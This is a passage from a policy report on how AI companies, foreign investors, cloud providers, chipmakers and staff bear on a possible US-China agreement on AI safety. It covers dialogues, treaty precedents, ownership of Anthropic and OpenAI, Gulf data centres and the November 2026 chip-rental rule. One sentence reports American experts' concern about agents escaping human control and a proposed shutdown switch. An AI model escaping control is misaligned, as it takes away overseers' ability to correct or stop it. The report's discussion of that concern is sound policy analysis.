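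A US-China forum could easily run into the same problem. Beijing might object to Anthropic, which it has publicly attacked, and Washington to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has relevant testing expertise but has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025. One solution would be to let each government fill a fixed number of observer seats and allow the other side to reject only one name, with written reasons.

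### Unofficial dialogue and the Asilomar process

Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, distinguish two kinds of unofficial meeting. *Track 1.5 dialogue* brings together outside experts and officials, who usually attend in a private capacity, while *Track 2 dialogue* includes no officials. Participants in either kind cannot commit a government, so they can test ideas that would be embarrassing to propose formally. These meetings cost little to hold, but a government can point to them as progress while doing nothing itself. It is a bad sign when the same people agree every year and none of their proposals reaches an official text.

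Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, counted twelve such dialogues between China and Western countries, according to Kimmel. Xu and Sun found in 2024 that most participants in recent dialogues were foreign policy and military specialists, and few came from industry. Engineers from industry might have helped them judge whether a proposed test was possible.

According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in several of these exchanges, the Chinese side mostly discussed chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright, while the Americans talked about catastrophic misuse and agents escaping human control. Some Americans suggested cooperating on safety tests and on limits to what agents may do without permission, and a few proposed a built-in shutdown switch for frontier systems. Some Chinese experts feared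 that joint testing would become a way to spy on their companies, an objection better discovered in exchanges like these than after two presidents have announced joint tests.

Some of the most direct company involvement has come through a new series of meetings about weapons of mass destruction. On 8 and 9 April 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities, think tanks and US national laboratories to Pacific Grove, California. The organisers, Shaw and colleagues, call the series the Asilomar process, after the 1975 conference there on the risks of genetic engineering. The conference secretariat later published seven principles, including that humans must keep meaningful control over the use of nuclear weapons and that AI developers must help to anticipate risks. The organisers say several leading AI companies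 and multiple states have endorsed the need to continue the process.

It is much easier for a company to endorse more meetings than to accept a principle that could delay a product. The organisers admit that many of the companies and investors behind AI do not yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility. They plan a second conference in April 2027 with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. By then, it would be reasonable to ask whether any developer has changed a test or a release because of the first conference.

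Scientists had voluntarily paused some experiments before the 1975 conference, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the conference's approach into safety guidelines. Researchers who received NIH grants had to follow the guidelines, but private companies could choose whether to do so. Most frontier AI researchers now work for private companies, so a government could not rely on research grants in the same way.

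### Companies that sign beside governments

Governments can sign a treaty while companies sign a separate document that states their duties. This gives negotiators a list of the companies that have accepted those duties, and keeps the companies out of the bargaining over the treaty itself. It takes longer to arrange because the two texts have to fit together, and companies may ask for something in return. Signs of failure are that companies don't sign, or that they sign and then refuse any check on their conduct.

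The satellite organisation Intelsat let companies sign a binding agreement. Its permanent rules, which opened for signature in 1971, consisted of two agreements. Governments signed the main one, and each government either signed the second, an operating agreement, or named a public or private telecommunications body to sign it. The United States named Comsat, a private company that Congress had set up through the Communications Satellite Act of 1962. Comsat sold shares to telephone companies and the public, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

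Comsat invested in Intelsat and voted on its board of governors, where voting power depended on investment shares. The main agreement left each company's relations with its own government to national law. The 1962 act required Comsat to notify the State Department of its business negotiations with foreign bodies, and required the department to advise Comsat on foreign policy. If a company left the operating agreement, its government had to take its place, name a replacement or leave Intelsat too.

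Under the temporary arrangements of 1964, the American company Comsat managed the system and began with about 61% of the investment. Other countries disliked how much power this gave one company. The 1971 agreement capped any one governor's votes at 40% and gradually handed management to an international staff.

A US-China agreement could also use two documents. The governments would promise to exchange alerts, and OpenAI, Alibaba and the other companies would sign an operating agreement on what to report, to whom and how quickly. Comsat had a strong reason to sign because Intelsat was its route into the international satellite business. But an AI company can sell its models without joining anything, so governments would have to give it a reason to sign, perhaps by making signature a condition of public contracts.

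Governments took a looser approach to private military and security companies. In September 2008, seventeen states, including the United States and China, completed the Montreux Document. The document, which is not a treaty, restates states' existing legal obligations and lists about seventy good practices for dealing with these companies. In November 2010, 58 companies signed a separate code for the industry in Geneva, the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers.

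By 2013 more than 700 companies had signed the code, but only 135 became founding members of the association created to oversee it. Switzerland then required security companies that operate abroad from Swiss territory to join the code. AI negotiators should similarly expect far fewer companies to accept oversight than to sign a code, unless a law or a large customer requires them to accept it.

### Giving companies a vote

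Employers have voted on international labour rules since 1919. Under the constitution of the International Labour Organization (ILO), each member state sends four delegates to the annual conference: two from the government, one for employers and one for workers. Governments choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations in the country, and every delegate votes individually. Adopting a convention requires two thirds of the votes cast.

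If everyone votes, employers hold a quarter of the votes, which is too few to block a convention alone but enough if just over a sixth of the government delegates join them. The conventions they help write bind only the states that ratify them, so an outvoted government can stay out, but it must put the text before its legislature or another competent authority within a year, or eighteen months in exceptional cases.

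Giving companies a vote warns negotiators early of industry resistance and makes it harder for companies to claim later that nobody listened. But it also lets an unhappy industry obstruct the organisation from inside. In 2012, employers' representatives disputed whether an International Labour Organization convention protected the right to strike, and the committee that reviews serious violations could not agree on which cases to examine.

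An ILO-style body for AI would work badly between two countries. Suppose the United States and China each sent two officials, one developer and one representative of the public, and a rule needed six of the eight votes. A Chinese developer would rarely vote against Chinese officials in public, so Beijing could probably count on all four of its delegates and block any rule. The American delegates might split, and the two American officials could lose by six votes to two on a matter of national security. Neither government is likely to accept that risk.

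### What the companies have asked for

Companies have gained access to leaders faster than they have gained formal roles. Trump took more than a dozen business leaders to Beijing in May 2026, including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to The Star's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI governance body with US, China* (2026). Huang and OpenAI's Sam Altman also attended the September state dinner for Xi, as Weissert (2026) reported in *Trump's state dinner for Xi features sea bass*. A dinner guest has no stated duties and need not disclose anything. Nvidia has a direct interest in American export controls on chips, and the public has no way to know whether Huang raised them at the dinner.

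The companies' most prominent appearance was at the Group of Seven (G7) summit in Évian, France, in June. Leaders met private companies in a formal summit session for only the second time in the group's 52-year history, according to Kirton (2026) in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*. The first time was with internet executives at Deauville in 2011. Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis attended the working lunch on 17 June. So did chief executives of AI companies from every G7 member and one from India, according to Bitter (2026) in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*.

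Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that Altman sat beside Trump and, according to an OpenAI official, was the first chief executive to speak. The executives discussed an international forum, possibly led by the United States, to set standards for advanced models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. G7 leaders agreed to share data and develop common methods for assessing models. They did so without China, and Bitter sees that absence as a problem for any claim to universal legitimacy.

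The companies disagree about China. Hours before the Beijing summit in May, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a US-led global body that included China. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency and suggested building it by linking the American testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with similar institutes abroad. A month later, after the G7 lunch, he spoke of a forum for "the different democratic countries". Amodei told the same lunch that cooperation should exclude China, according to an unnamed source quoted by CNBC, whose report was carried in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

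In July the companies' leaders proposed more detailed plans. Altman called for a forum that would analyse risks impartially and give access to the technology to countries and companies that followed its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). That wording does not exclude China. Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. That authority is a private organisation that the brokerage industry funds and a federal agency supervises.

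The White House has shown little enthusiasm for global bodies, and Stan reported that the United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Companies have found seats more easily in UN bodies with broader aims. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a new commission of about 44 members, including presidents, prime ministers, and executives such as Huang and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Its stated priority is bringing AI's benefits to the 2.2 billion people still offline, which has little to do with strategic stability.

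### A technical exchange or a negotiation?

Companies pose less of a problem if governments are only comparing methods. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Singer (2026) wants the two countries to begin by discussing how they test models for extreme risks. Singer says the US government should work closely with developers, who know their products best, while remembering that they have their own interests. Officials should not share the prompts they use to make models reveal sensitive data, or specialist biological knowledge that could make a model more dangerous. Someone who understands the material would have to check each presentation beforehand, and officials may need the developers for that too.

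MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want an even more modest arrangement. Experts from government agencies would meet regularly to share research and safety practices, without trading concessions. The two sides would postpone talk of red lines and release restrictions until they had built some trust, and would keep export controls and access to American models off the agenda. Under this plan, a company could explain how it tests models for hacking ability without helping to decide whether a competitor may release one.

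Keeping the discussion so narrow may be hard. Once American officials explain which tests they consider adequate, Chinese officials can ask why a particular American company skipped one. The choice of tests also has commercial effects. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who favours exchanges on incident reports and testing methods. But Cai says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone, and might see a test designed by OpenAI and presented by the Commerce Department as one of those frameworks.

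For a piece published before the September summit, Kimmel tried to find out which subjects were politically feasible. Kimmel polled seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in unofficial dialogue or AI safety work. They rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for both the chance of meaningful progress and importance. Kimmel found the former officials through professional contacts, and the others through contacts and referrals.

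Both groups thought cooperation on the issues would be valuable. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The leading topics on feasibility and value combined included chemical, biological and nuclear threats from current or near-future models, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and renewed talks on nuclear risk.

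Thirteen people cannot represent everyone who works on US-China relations or AI safety. If one of the seven former officials had given a topic a 5 instead of a 1, the group's average would have moved by almost 0.6 points, which could easily change a ranking. A couple of people who gave high marks to everything could have produced much of the apparently consistent difference between the groups. The difference also has a plausible explanation, since former officials have watched many dialogues collapse and people who organise unofficial ones presumably think they can work. The poll is useful for choosing which topics to try first, but not for estimating their odds of success.

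Kimmel did not ask which topics need companies to take part. Of the former officials' two favourite topics, governments can discuss human control of nuclear weapons largely by themselves, but fixing open-source software would require them to work closely with AI developers, whose models find the flaws, and with the volunteers and companies that maintain the code.

### Would the companies write rules to suit themselves?

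Economists call it *regulatory capture* when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's own interests. A developer could do this without opposing safety, for example by recommending a definition of "serious incident" that excludes its own recent failures. A company that sells only closed models could argue for strict limits on open-weight releases, which would hurt its Chinese competitors far more than itself. That argument might be correct, and officials would have trouble separating the honest part from the self-interested part.

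Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as their wealth and political influence grow. The people who run these companies tend to believe strongly in advanced AI, and they stand to gain much from building it. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls the companies' standards proposal "obviously self-serving" but still worth accepting with changes. These changes would bring in civil society, put governments in charge of the process and make the results enforceable. The paper also warns that companies would prefer to confine standards to technical matters, which would give an appearance of accountability without much substance.

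The clearest precedent for companies capturing government talks comes from trade. In the 1980s about a dozen American companies, including Pfizer and IBM, formed a committee to seek worldwide protection for patents and copyrights. With industry groups from Europe and Japan, they drafted a detailed proposal and pressed their governments to adopt it. Although the companies took no formal part in the negotiations, the proposal became the basis for much of the 1994 agreement on intellectual property, which binds members of the World Trade Organization. The committee's adviser, Jacques Gorlin, later told the political scientist Susan Sell that the companies had got 95% of what they wanted.

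The usual argument for including companies is that governments know too little to negotiate alone. Kirton notes that no G7 leader is an expert on AI and that Anthropic's Mythos model shocked all of them. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing, where the people who know how to test models are often not the people with the power to make decisions. Small teams inside the companies have the deepest knowledge. Asia Society concludes that an agreement will need some way for the companies to contribute.

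The June order against Anthropic supports this reply. If officials had spent an hour with the company's engineers beforehand, they might have learned that barring foreign users would take both models offline for everyone, though the meeting would also have alerted the company to the coming order.

But a government's ignorance is a weak reason to give companies power over the text when officials can question them instead. An aviation official can ask Boeing how a wing fails without letting the company decide how much failure is acceptable. Altman made a similar point when he told the G7 leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". Officials can also use the disagreements between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken different positions on China, so each has reason to point out weaknesses in the other's advice. This helps less where they agree, such as on protecting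 trade secrets or avoiding limits on training.

### Keeping the expertise and limiting the influence

Disclosure of interests is the easiest safeguard. An adviser should disclose shares, recent employers and promised jobs, as well as which clauses in the draft would help or hurt the adviser's company. The information about clauses is more useful because the adviser's employer is already known. Disclosure does not show whether an interest has affected the advice. Brookings' article on the G7 discloses that Google and Meta donate to the institution and states that they did not influence its conclusions. Readers can take the donations into account but cannot check whether the donors influenced the conclusions.

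Governments can also borrow experts for short periods and rotate them among companies. In June 2026 Trump proposed a national security reserve for AI, staffed with people from the private sector. Rotation prevents one company from becoming the government's only source of advice, but it does not remove the interests that all developers share. The government also loses experience each time an expert leaves. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, reportedly stepped down in March 2026 when he reached the 130-day limit for temporary government employees. Chinese negotiators who stay in their posts for years would have an advantage over Americans who leave after a few months.

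Government testers offer stronger protection than knowing a company's motives, because they can check its claims. Since April 2024 the US nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting for their ability to help with nuclear and radiological weapons. CAISI has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A delegation that included some of these testers would need far less help from the companies.

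Even government testers depend on companies and politicians. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its findings could stop cooperating. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because Burns had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. Shaw and colleagues note that qualified people are already scarce, and excluding everyone who has worked for a frontier developer would leave very few. It would be more practical to bar testers from owning shares in AI companies and require a waiting period before they return to work for one.

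China has no direct equivalent of CAISI. Its AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutions that does not test models, although several of its members do. One of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has published a framework for managing frontier risks but also develops models. American negotiators would therefore have to ask about the interests of their Chinese counterparts as well as those of their own advisers.

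The first talks would probably work best with government testers in the room and company engineers available by telephone, with the engineers' interests on file. Companies could sign a separate document on incident reporting once the governments had settled the main terms. Before that, officials could give several developers the same invented incident, without warning, and measure how long each takes to report it. They would then have their own figures to check any company's claim that a 24-hour deadline was impossible.

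## Accounting for foreign investors, cloud partners and staff

An American developer that agrees to carry out a promise may need help from people who do not work for it and whom Washington does not govern. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Both developers run their models in other companies' data centres, and many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. Most of these ties would not affect an agreement with China, but a few could cause it to fail.

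### Four questions to ask

An official mapping a developer's ties can start by asking four questions about each outsider. Could it stop the developer from complying with a deal, for example by refusing to switch off a server? Could it learn secrets, such as model weights or the contents of a confidential incident report? Could it lobby a government for or against the deal? Would it lose money from the deal, and so have a reason to obstruct or lobby?

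Who is involved or affected depends on what is promised. A chip supplier has no part in sending an incident alert within 48 hours, but it would lose sales if two governments capped the size of training runs. A shareholder without a vote can do little about either promise except complain to a minister.

The official also has to find out who controls an investor and whose money it invests. Abu Dhabi launched MGX with two founding partners, the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42, according to Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the emirate's deputy ruler, according to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026). He is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the chairman of G42. Pension funds and other institutions from around the world also put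 money into MGX's new AI fund, which closed at $49 billion, according to 卜, in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*.

### Shares, votes and contracts

Anthropic's ownership is the best documented, because the company listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and had to publish its rules. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out several classes of share. Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each. Class N shares have the same claim on profits but generally no vote, and most of their holders are business partners. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote.

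That vote fills only three of the seven board seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors, and that its trustees choose their own successors. An investor therefore cannot take over the board by buying shares.

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, all in Class N shares, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all, but a contract caps how much it can convert. Google also accepted an ownership limit. It agreed to buy $10 billion of shares at the listing, but would have received fewer shares and a loan note if the full purchase had taken it over a set threshold, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

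Varghese, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Emirati fund MGX bought more Anthropic shares in the public offering. Those shares have votes, so MGX, unlike Amazon, has a small say in general matters. This makes little practical difference, because the founders can outvote all the Class A holders combined.

The fund's total stake is not public, but its spokesperson put the unrealised gain at about $20 billion at the first day's closing price. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic's largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) gives Anthropic's fully diluted value that day as just below $1.8 trillion. The gain was therefore worth about 1.1% of the company, so the total stake must be somewhat larger than that.

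Contracts give the cloud companies more influence over Anthropic than their shares do. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which lets those companies see its prices and terms. Anthropic warns investors that these partners may put their own computing needs, or those of its competitors, ahead of Anthropic's.

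The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD chips, and it paid half of that at the listing. If an agreement between governments delayed a new data centre, it could also delay part of the remaining investment. Zinner finds no sign that any supplier has used such rights to put pressure on Anthropic.

The most important right an outsider holds at OpenAI is Microsoft's access to its technology. Fortune (2025) reported that the restructuring of October 2025 gave Microsoft 27% of the company and access to its technology through 2032, including any model that an independent panel judges to be artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation kept control. If Washington promised that OpenAI would keep a dangerous model to itself, Washington would have to bind Microsoft as well.

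SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, held about 11% of OpenAI by December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It reportedly sold $5.8 billion of Nvidia stock and borrowed $11.5 billion against its shares in the chip designer Arm to help pay for its investment. SoftBank also has "financial responsibility" for Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres for OpenAI, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, chairs it, according to TechInformed. SoftBank has a strong reason to ask the Japanese government to oppose a long pause because it has borrowed so much to back one developer.

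Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026) describes the $122 billion round that followed in March and valued OpenAI at $852 billion. SoftBank and Nvidia each committed to two further payments of $10 billion, due in July and October. Another $35 billion from Amazon depends on conditions such as OpenAI listing its shares before the end of 2028. A suspension that delayed the listing could delay Amazon's money without any investor vote.

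MGX co-led the same round, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), but Axios lists it among at least a dozen investors who together contributed the last $7 billion. Even that $7 billion would have bought less than 1% of OpenAI.

Gulf states have also invested in xAI, the third large American start-up. When xAI announced a $20 billion round in January 2026, it named MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors. Elon Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, the following month. The site that published 卜's article also reported that Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti state funds put billions of dollars into SpaceX's share offering in June. Musk controls the company, so these investors have no obvious way to block a decision.

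American law already separates passive investors from influential ones. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can review even a small foreign stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor also gets a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a part in decisions about the technology. The Treasury chairs the committee and leads the AI talks with China, so American negotiators can find out what conditions the committee has set, but Chinese negotiators cannot because the committee's files are confidential.

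### Does foreign money change anything?

There is a good case that Gulf investment changes little. The Gulf funds' known stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI are small, and American law applies to a developer whoever owns its shares. A fund also couldn't do much damage by threatening to sell. Bloomberg reported orders for close to seven times the shares Anthropic offered in November, and the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the sale. MGX owns parts of three competing developers, so it has less reason than most investors to fight for one of them.

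Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more cautious version of this argument in an internal memo that WIRED published in July 2025. He explained why the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar despite his misgivings about enriching authoritarian governments. He distinguished accepting investment from building large training clusters in the Gulf, which he opposed. But he conceded that investors could gain some soft power by offering the prospect of more funding, which might make their later requests harder to refuse.

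Soft power of this kind depends on how badly a company needs its next funding round. Anthropic has needed new funding much less since its listing, while a start-up that will run out of cash in eight months is in a weaker position. Chinese developers have also taken Gulf money. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that a fund belonging to Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had invested in Z.ai.

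Investors can also approach the US government directly, and a fund with access like MGX's doesn't need a seat on a developer's board to be heard. In May 2025 World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, announced that MGX would use its digital dollar for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance. Two weeks later Trump was in Abu Dhabi to announce a vast data centre campus that G42 would build. The White House has denied any connection, and the dates do not prove one.

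So a negotiator's brief needs only a line or two on the money itself. Abu Dhabi matters more as a host of data centres than as an investor, because the same sheikh chairs both the investor and the company building them.

### Data centres in the Gulf

Developers usually train a frontier model at one or a few very large sites, where tens of thousands of chips work together for weeks. A company can serve a model, meaning run it to answer users, in many places at once. Developers often do this near their customers to reduce delays and satisfy local data rules. For example, a German bank's staff can use Claude on Amazon's servers in Frankfurt, but those servers need a working copy of the model's weights.

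A promise to limit training therefore applies to a few sites, but a promise to protect a model's weights or switch it off applies to every site that serves the model, and several companies may operate those sites.

Even a single domestic site can involve several owners. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a $36 billion debt deal in which a separate company buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, for data centres reportedly in states including New York, Texas and Louisiana. The lenders expect rent throughout the lease and would want to know who pays it if a government orders the chips to be left idle.

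The Abu Dhabi campus is the most important foreign case. The May 2025 plan was for five gigawatts of capacity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco then announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt part of the campus, and planned to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026. G42 would build Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

The chips have to come from the United States. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The first approvals, which the Commerce Department gave in November 2025, were much smaller. They covered up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, or the equivalent, for each of two companies, G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company that planned a 500-megawatt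 data centre with xAI.

If Washington promised to stop a dangerous training run, OpenAI could end its own run in Abu Dhabi from San Francisco without anyone's permission, provided it still controlled the machines. The Emirati authorities could cut the power, keep inspectors out or hold on to the hardware after a dispute. The UAE would also lose a lot of money if an agreement left the campus half empty, so it would probably lobby hard against a strict cap on training.

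G42's own chips are a separate problem, because an Emirati company could use them to train a model that neither the American nor the Chinese government had made any promises about. American officials would still have some influence, because the UAE needs licences for the next shipment and for spare parts.

They have used that influence before. G42 had already agreed to remove equipment made by China's Huawei from its systems when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. American officials had worried that technology might pass through G42 to China. Chinese officials could now reasonably worry that an Emirati data centre full of American equipment is an American outpost.

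### The rule on renting chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies found ways to use them elsewhere, including by buying them through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reported that it was unclear to what extent Chinese firms with operations in countries such as Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips this way without the required licences. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that such subsidiaries need a licence wherever they operate, and had needed one since November 2023. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) says this resolved an ambiguity left by the withdrawal of a Biden-era rule.

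A Chinese developer could still rent chips in someone else's data centre. BIS (2026) released a rule to address this on 15 November and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Treasury, which was discussing AI cooperation with Beijing, had therefore just helped to cut off part of China's computing supply.

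Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's briefing, explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. The rule also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. This avoids some of the legal doubt about the June letter to Anthropic, because the rule controls the movement and use of chips, which Commerce clearly regulates, instead of treating remote access itself as an export.

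The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. One Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At half their rated speed, that many chips could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about four months, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take them more than eight years. The rule is therefore much better at preventing the largest training runs than smaller but still useful ones.

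The limit covers linked data centres as well as single ones, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a networked cluster across buildings. But a Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one very large model that way, though it could serve customers or run many smaller experiments.

Data centres that already provide this much power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they don't, they "face future export restrictions". The wording reflects how little control Washington has over chips that have already been exported. It can refuse to let an operator have the next generation of chips, but it cannot easily shut down those already running in a data centre in Johor.

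The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. It formally abolishes most of the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights, which the government had not enforced since May 2025. Without that category, an American promise to keep closed weights at home would need a new legal basis or another letter like the one in June.

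The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. The rule does not go that far. If the estimate is roughly right, though, Moonshot would release less often but stay in business, and China's commerce ministry would have a figure to bring to the talks. American negotiators could offer licences for particular data centres in return for safety tests or customer records, though this would be unpopular in Congress.

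### Asking cloud providers to keep watch

In the earlier example of a release involving three states, the country hosting the data centre had banned dangerous releases but never inspected anything. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes that such a government could meet its due diligence obligation by regulating the cloud provider. The proposal concerns AI-enabled influence, hacking and surveillance operations that do cumulative harm without amounting to a use of force, but the method would also suit other promises.

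Cloud providers can identify customers, keep records, monitor some uses and cut off access. Under the proposal, a government would require them to do these things. How much a provider had to do would depend on the severity and likelihood of the harm, what the provider knew, and how much control it had over the machines and influence over the customer. The provider would answer to national law, and the state would remain responsible under international law.

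Suppose an unknown company rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia for 60 days. The cloud provider can calculate from the bill alone that the chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations at half speed, enough to exceed the EU's threshold for the most capable models. It could then check who owns the customer and notify a regulator. The bill would not show whether the customer had trained one big model or used an old one to answer millions of questions. To find out, the provider might have to ask the customer or look at how the chips exchanged data.

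In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed customer checks of this kind for foreign users of American clouds who trained large models, but it had not completed the rule when President Biden left office. A similar requirement in a US-China agreement would need to cover Chinese providers such as Alibaba Cloud. The two governments would also have to use the same thresholds, because customers could otherwise choose the provider with looser checks.

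Cloud providers have commercial interests in the developers they would report on. Anthropic says Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Google might report a competitor's suspicious run more promptly than one by a company it partly owns. But ownership doesn't always stop a provider from reporting. Amazon reportedly warned officials about Fable in June despite its large stake in Anthropic.

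The proposal also misses developers that own their machines. Google can train Gemini in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself. A government would need to impose the same duties directly on the developer and have someone else check the records.

### Nvidia's interest in China

Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips and would like to sell more of them in China. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, its revenue there was about $17 billion, 13% of its total. In April 2025, the US government began requiring export licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock and purchase commitments. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls mostly help Chinese competitors such as Huawei.

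The policy has since moved somewhat in Nvidia's favor. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include proof of sufficient supply in the United States, independent testing there, and checks on customers and remote users. Beijing has discouraged companies from buying American chips, to help its own industry. The Information has put one set of Nvidia chip sales to China at more than $7 billion.

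Nvidia matters little to promises to report incidents or switch off models, because it cannot stop a developer from doing either. It would have more reason to oppose a treaty that limited training, since it would lose a sale for every chip the treaty kept out of a data centre, and it has the money and the access to presidents to argue against one. But the company could gain from a deal that exchanged Chinese safety commitments for looser export controls. It might therefore support talks in public while opposing limits on computing power.

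Nvidia has promised to invest billions in OpenAI and owns shares in Anthropic, which has publicly supported tight chip controls on China. An official who hears the same argument from a chip company and a developer should check whether one has a stake in the other.

Nvidia could also help, because its sales records show which distributors bought large numbers of chips. Neither government fully knows where those chips went afterwards. Nvidia is more likely to share the records if sharing them helps it keep its export licences.

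### Foreign staff

American developers do not routinely publish their researchers' nationalities, so the figures come from outside the companies. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. In roughly the top fifth of this group, 38% of those working at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The study covered universities as well as companies, and it recorded where people studied rather than their nationality.

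More recent but less reliable figures come from a list of 44 members of Meta's new superintelligence laboratory that circulated online in July 2025. According to the list, which Meta did not confirm, half came from China and three quarters were first-generation immigrants. Even if the true shares are somewhat lower, a large American developer could not easily do without its foreign researchers.

Most leading Chinese AI scientists who come to work in the United States stay. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment found that, of 100 such scientists working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

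Deemed export rules affect fewer people than these figures suggest. They depend on a person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, and do not apply to American citizens, green-card holders or people granted asylum. A researcher born in Shanghai who has a green card can work on controlled technology without a licence, while a colleague on a work visa might need one. If the colleague has since become a Canadian citizen, the rules treat them as Canadian, not Chinese.

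An agreement with China could accidentally shut out foreign employees, as the June letter to Anthropic briefly did. If the agreement classified incident reports or safety tests as controlled technology, some of the foreign staff best able to write them might lose access to them.

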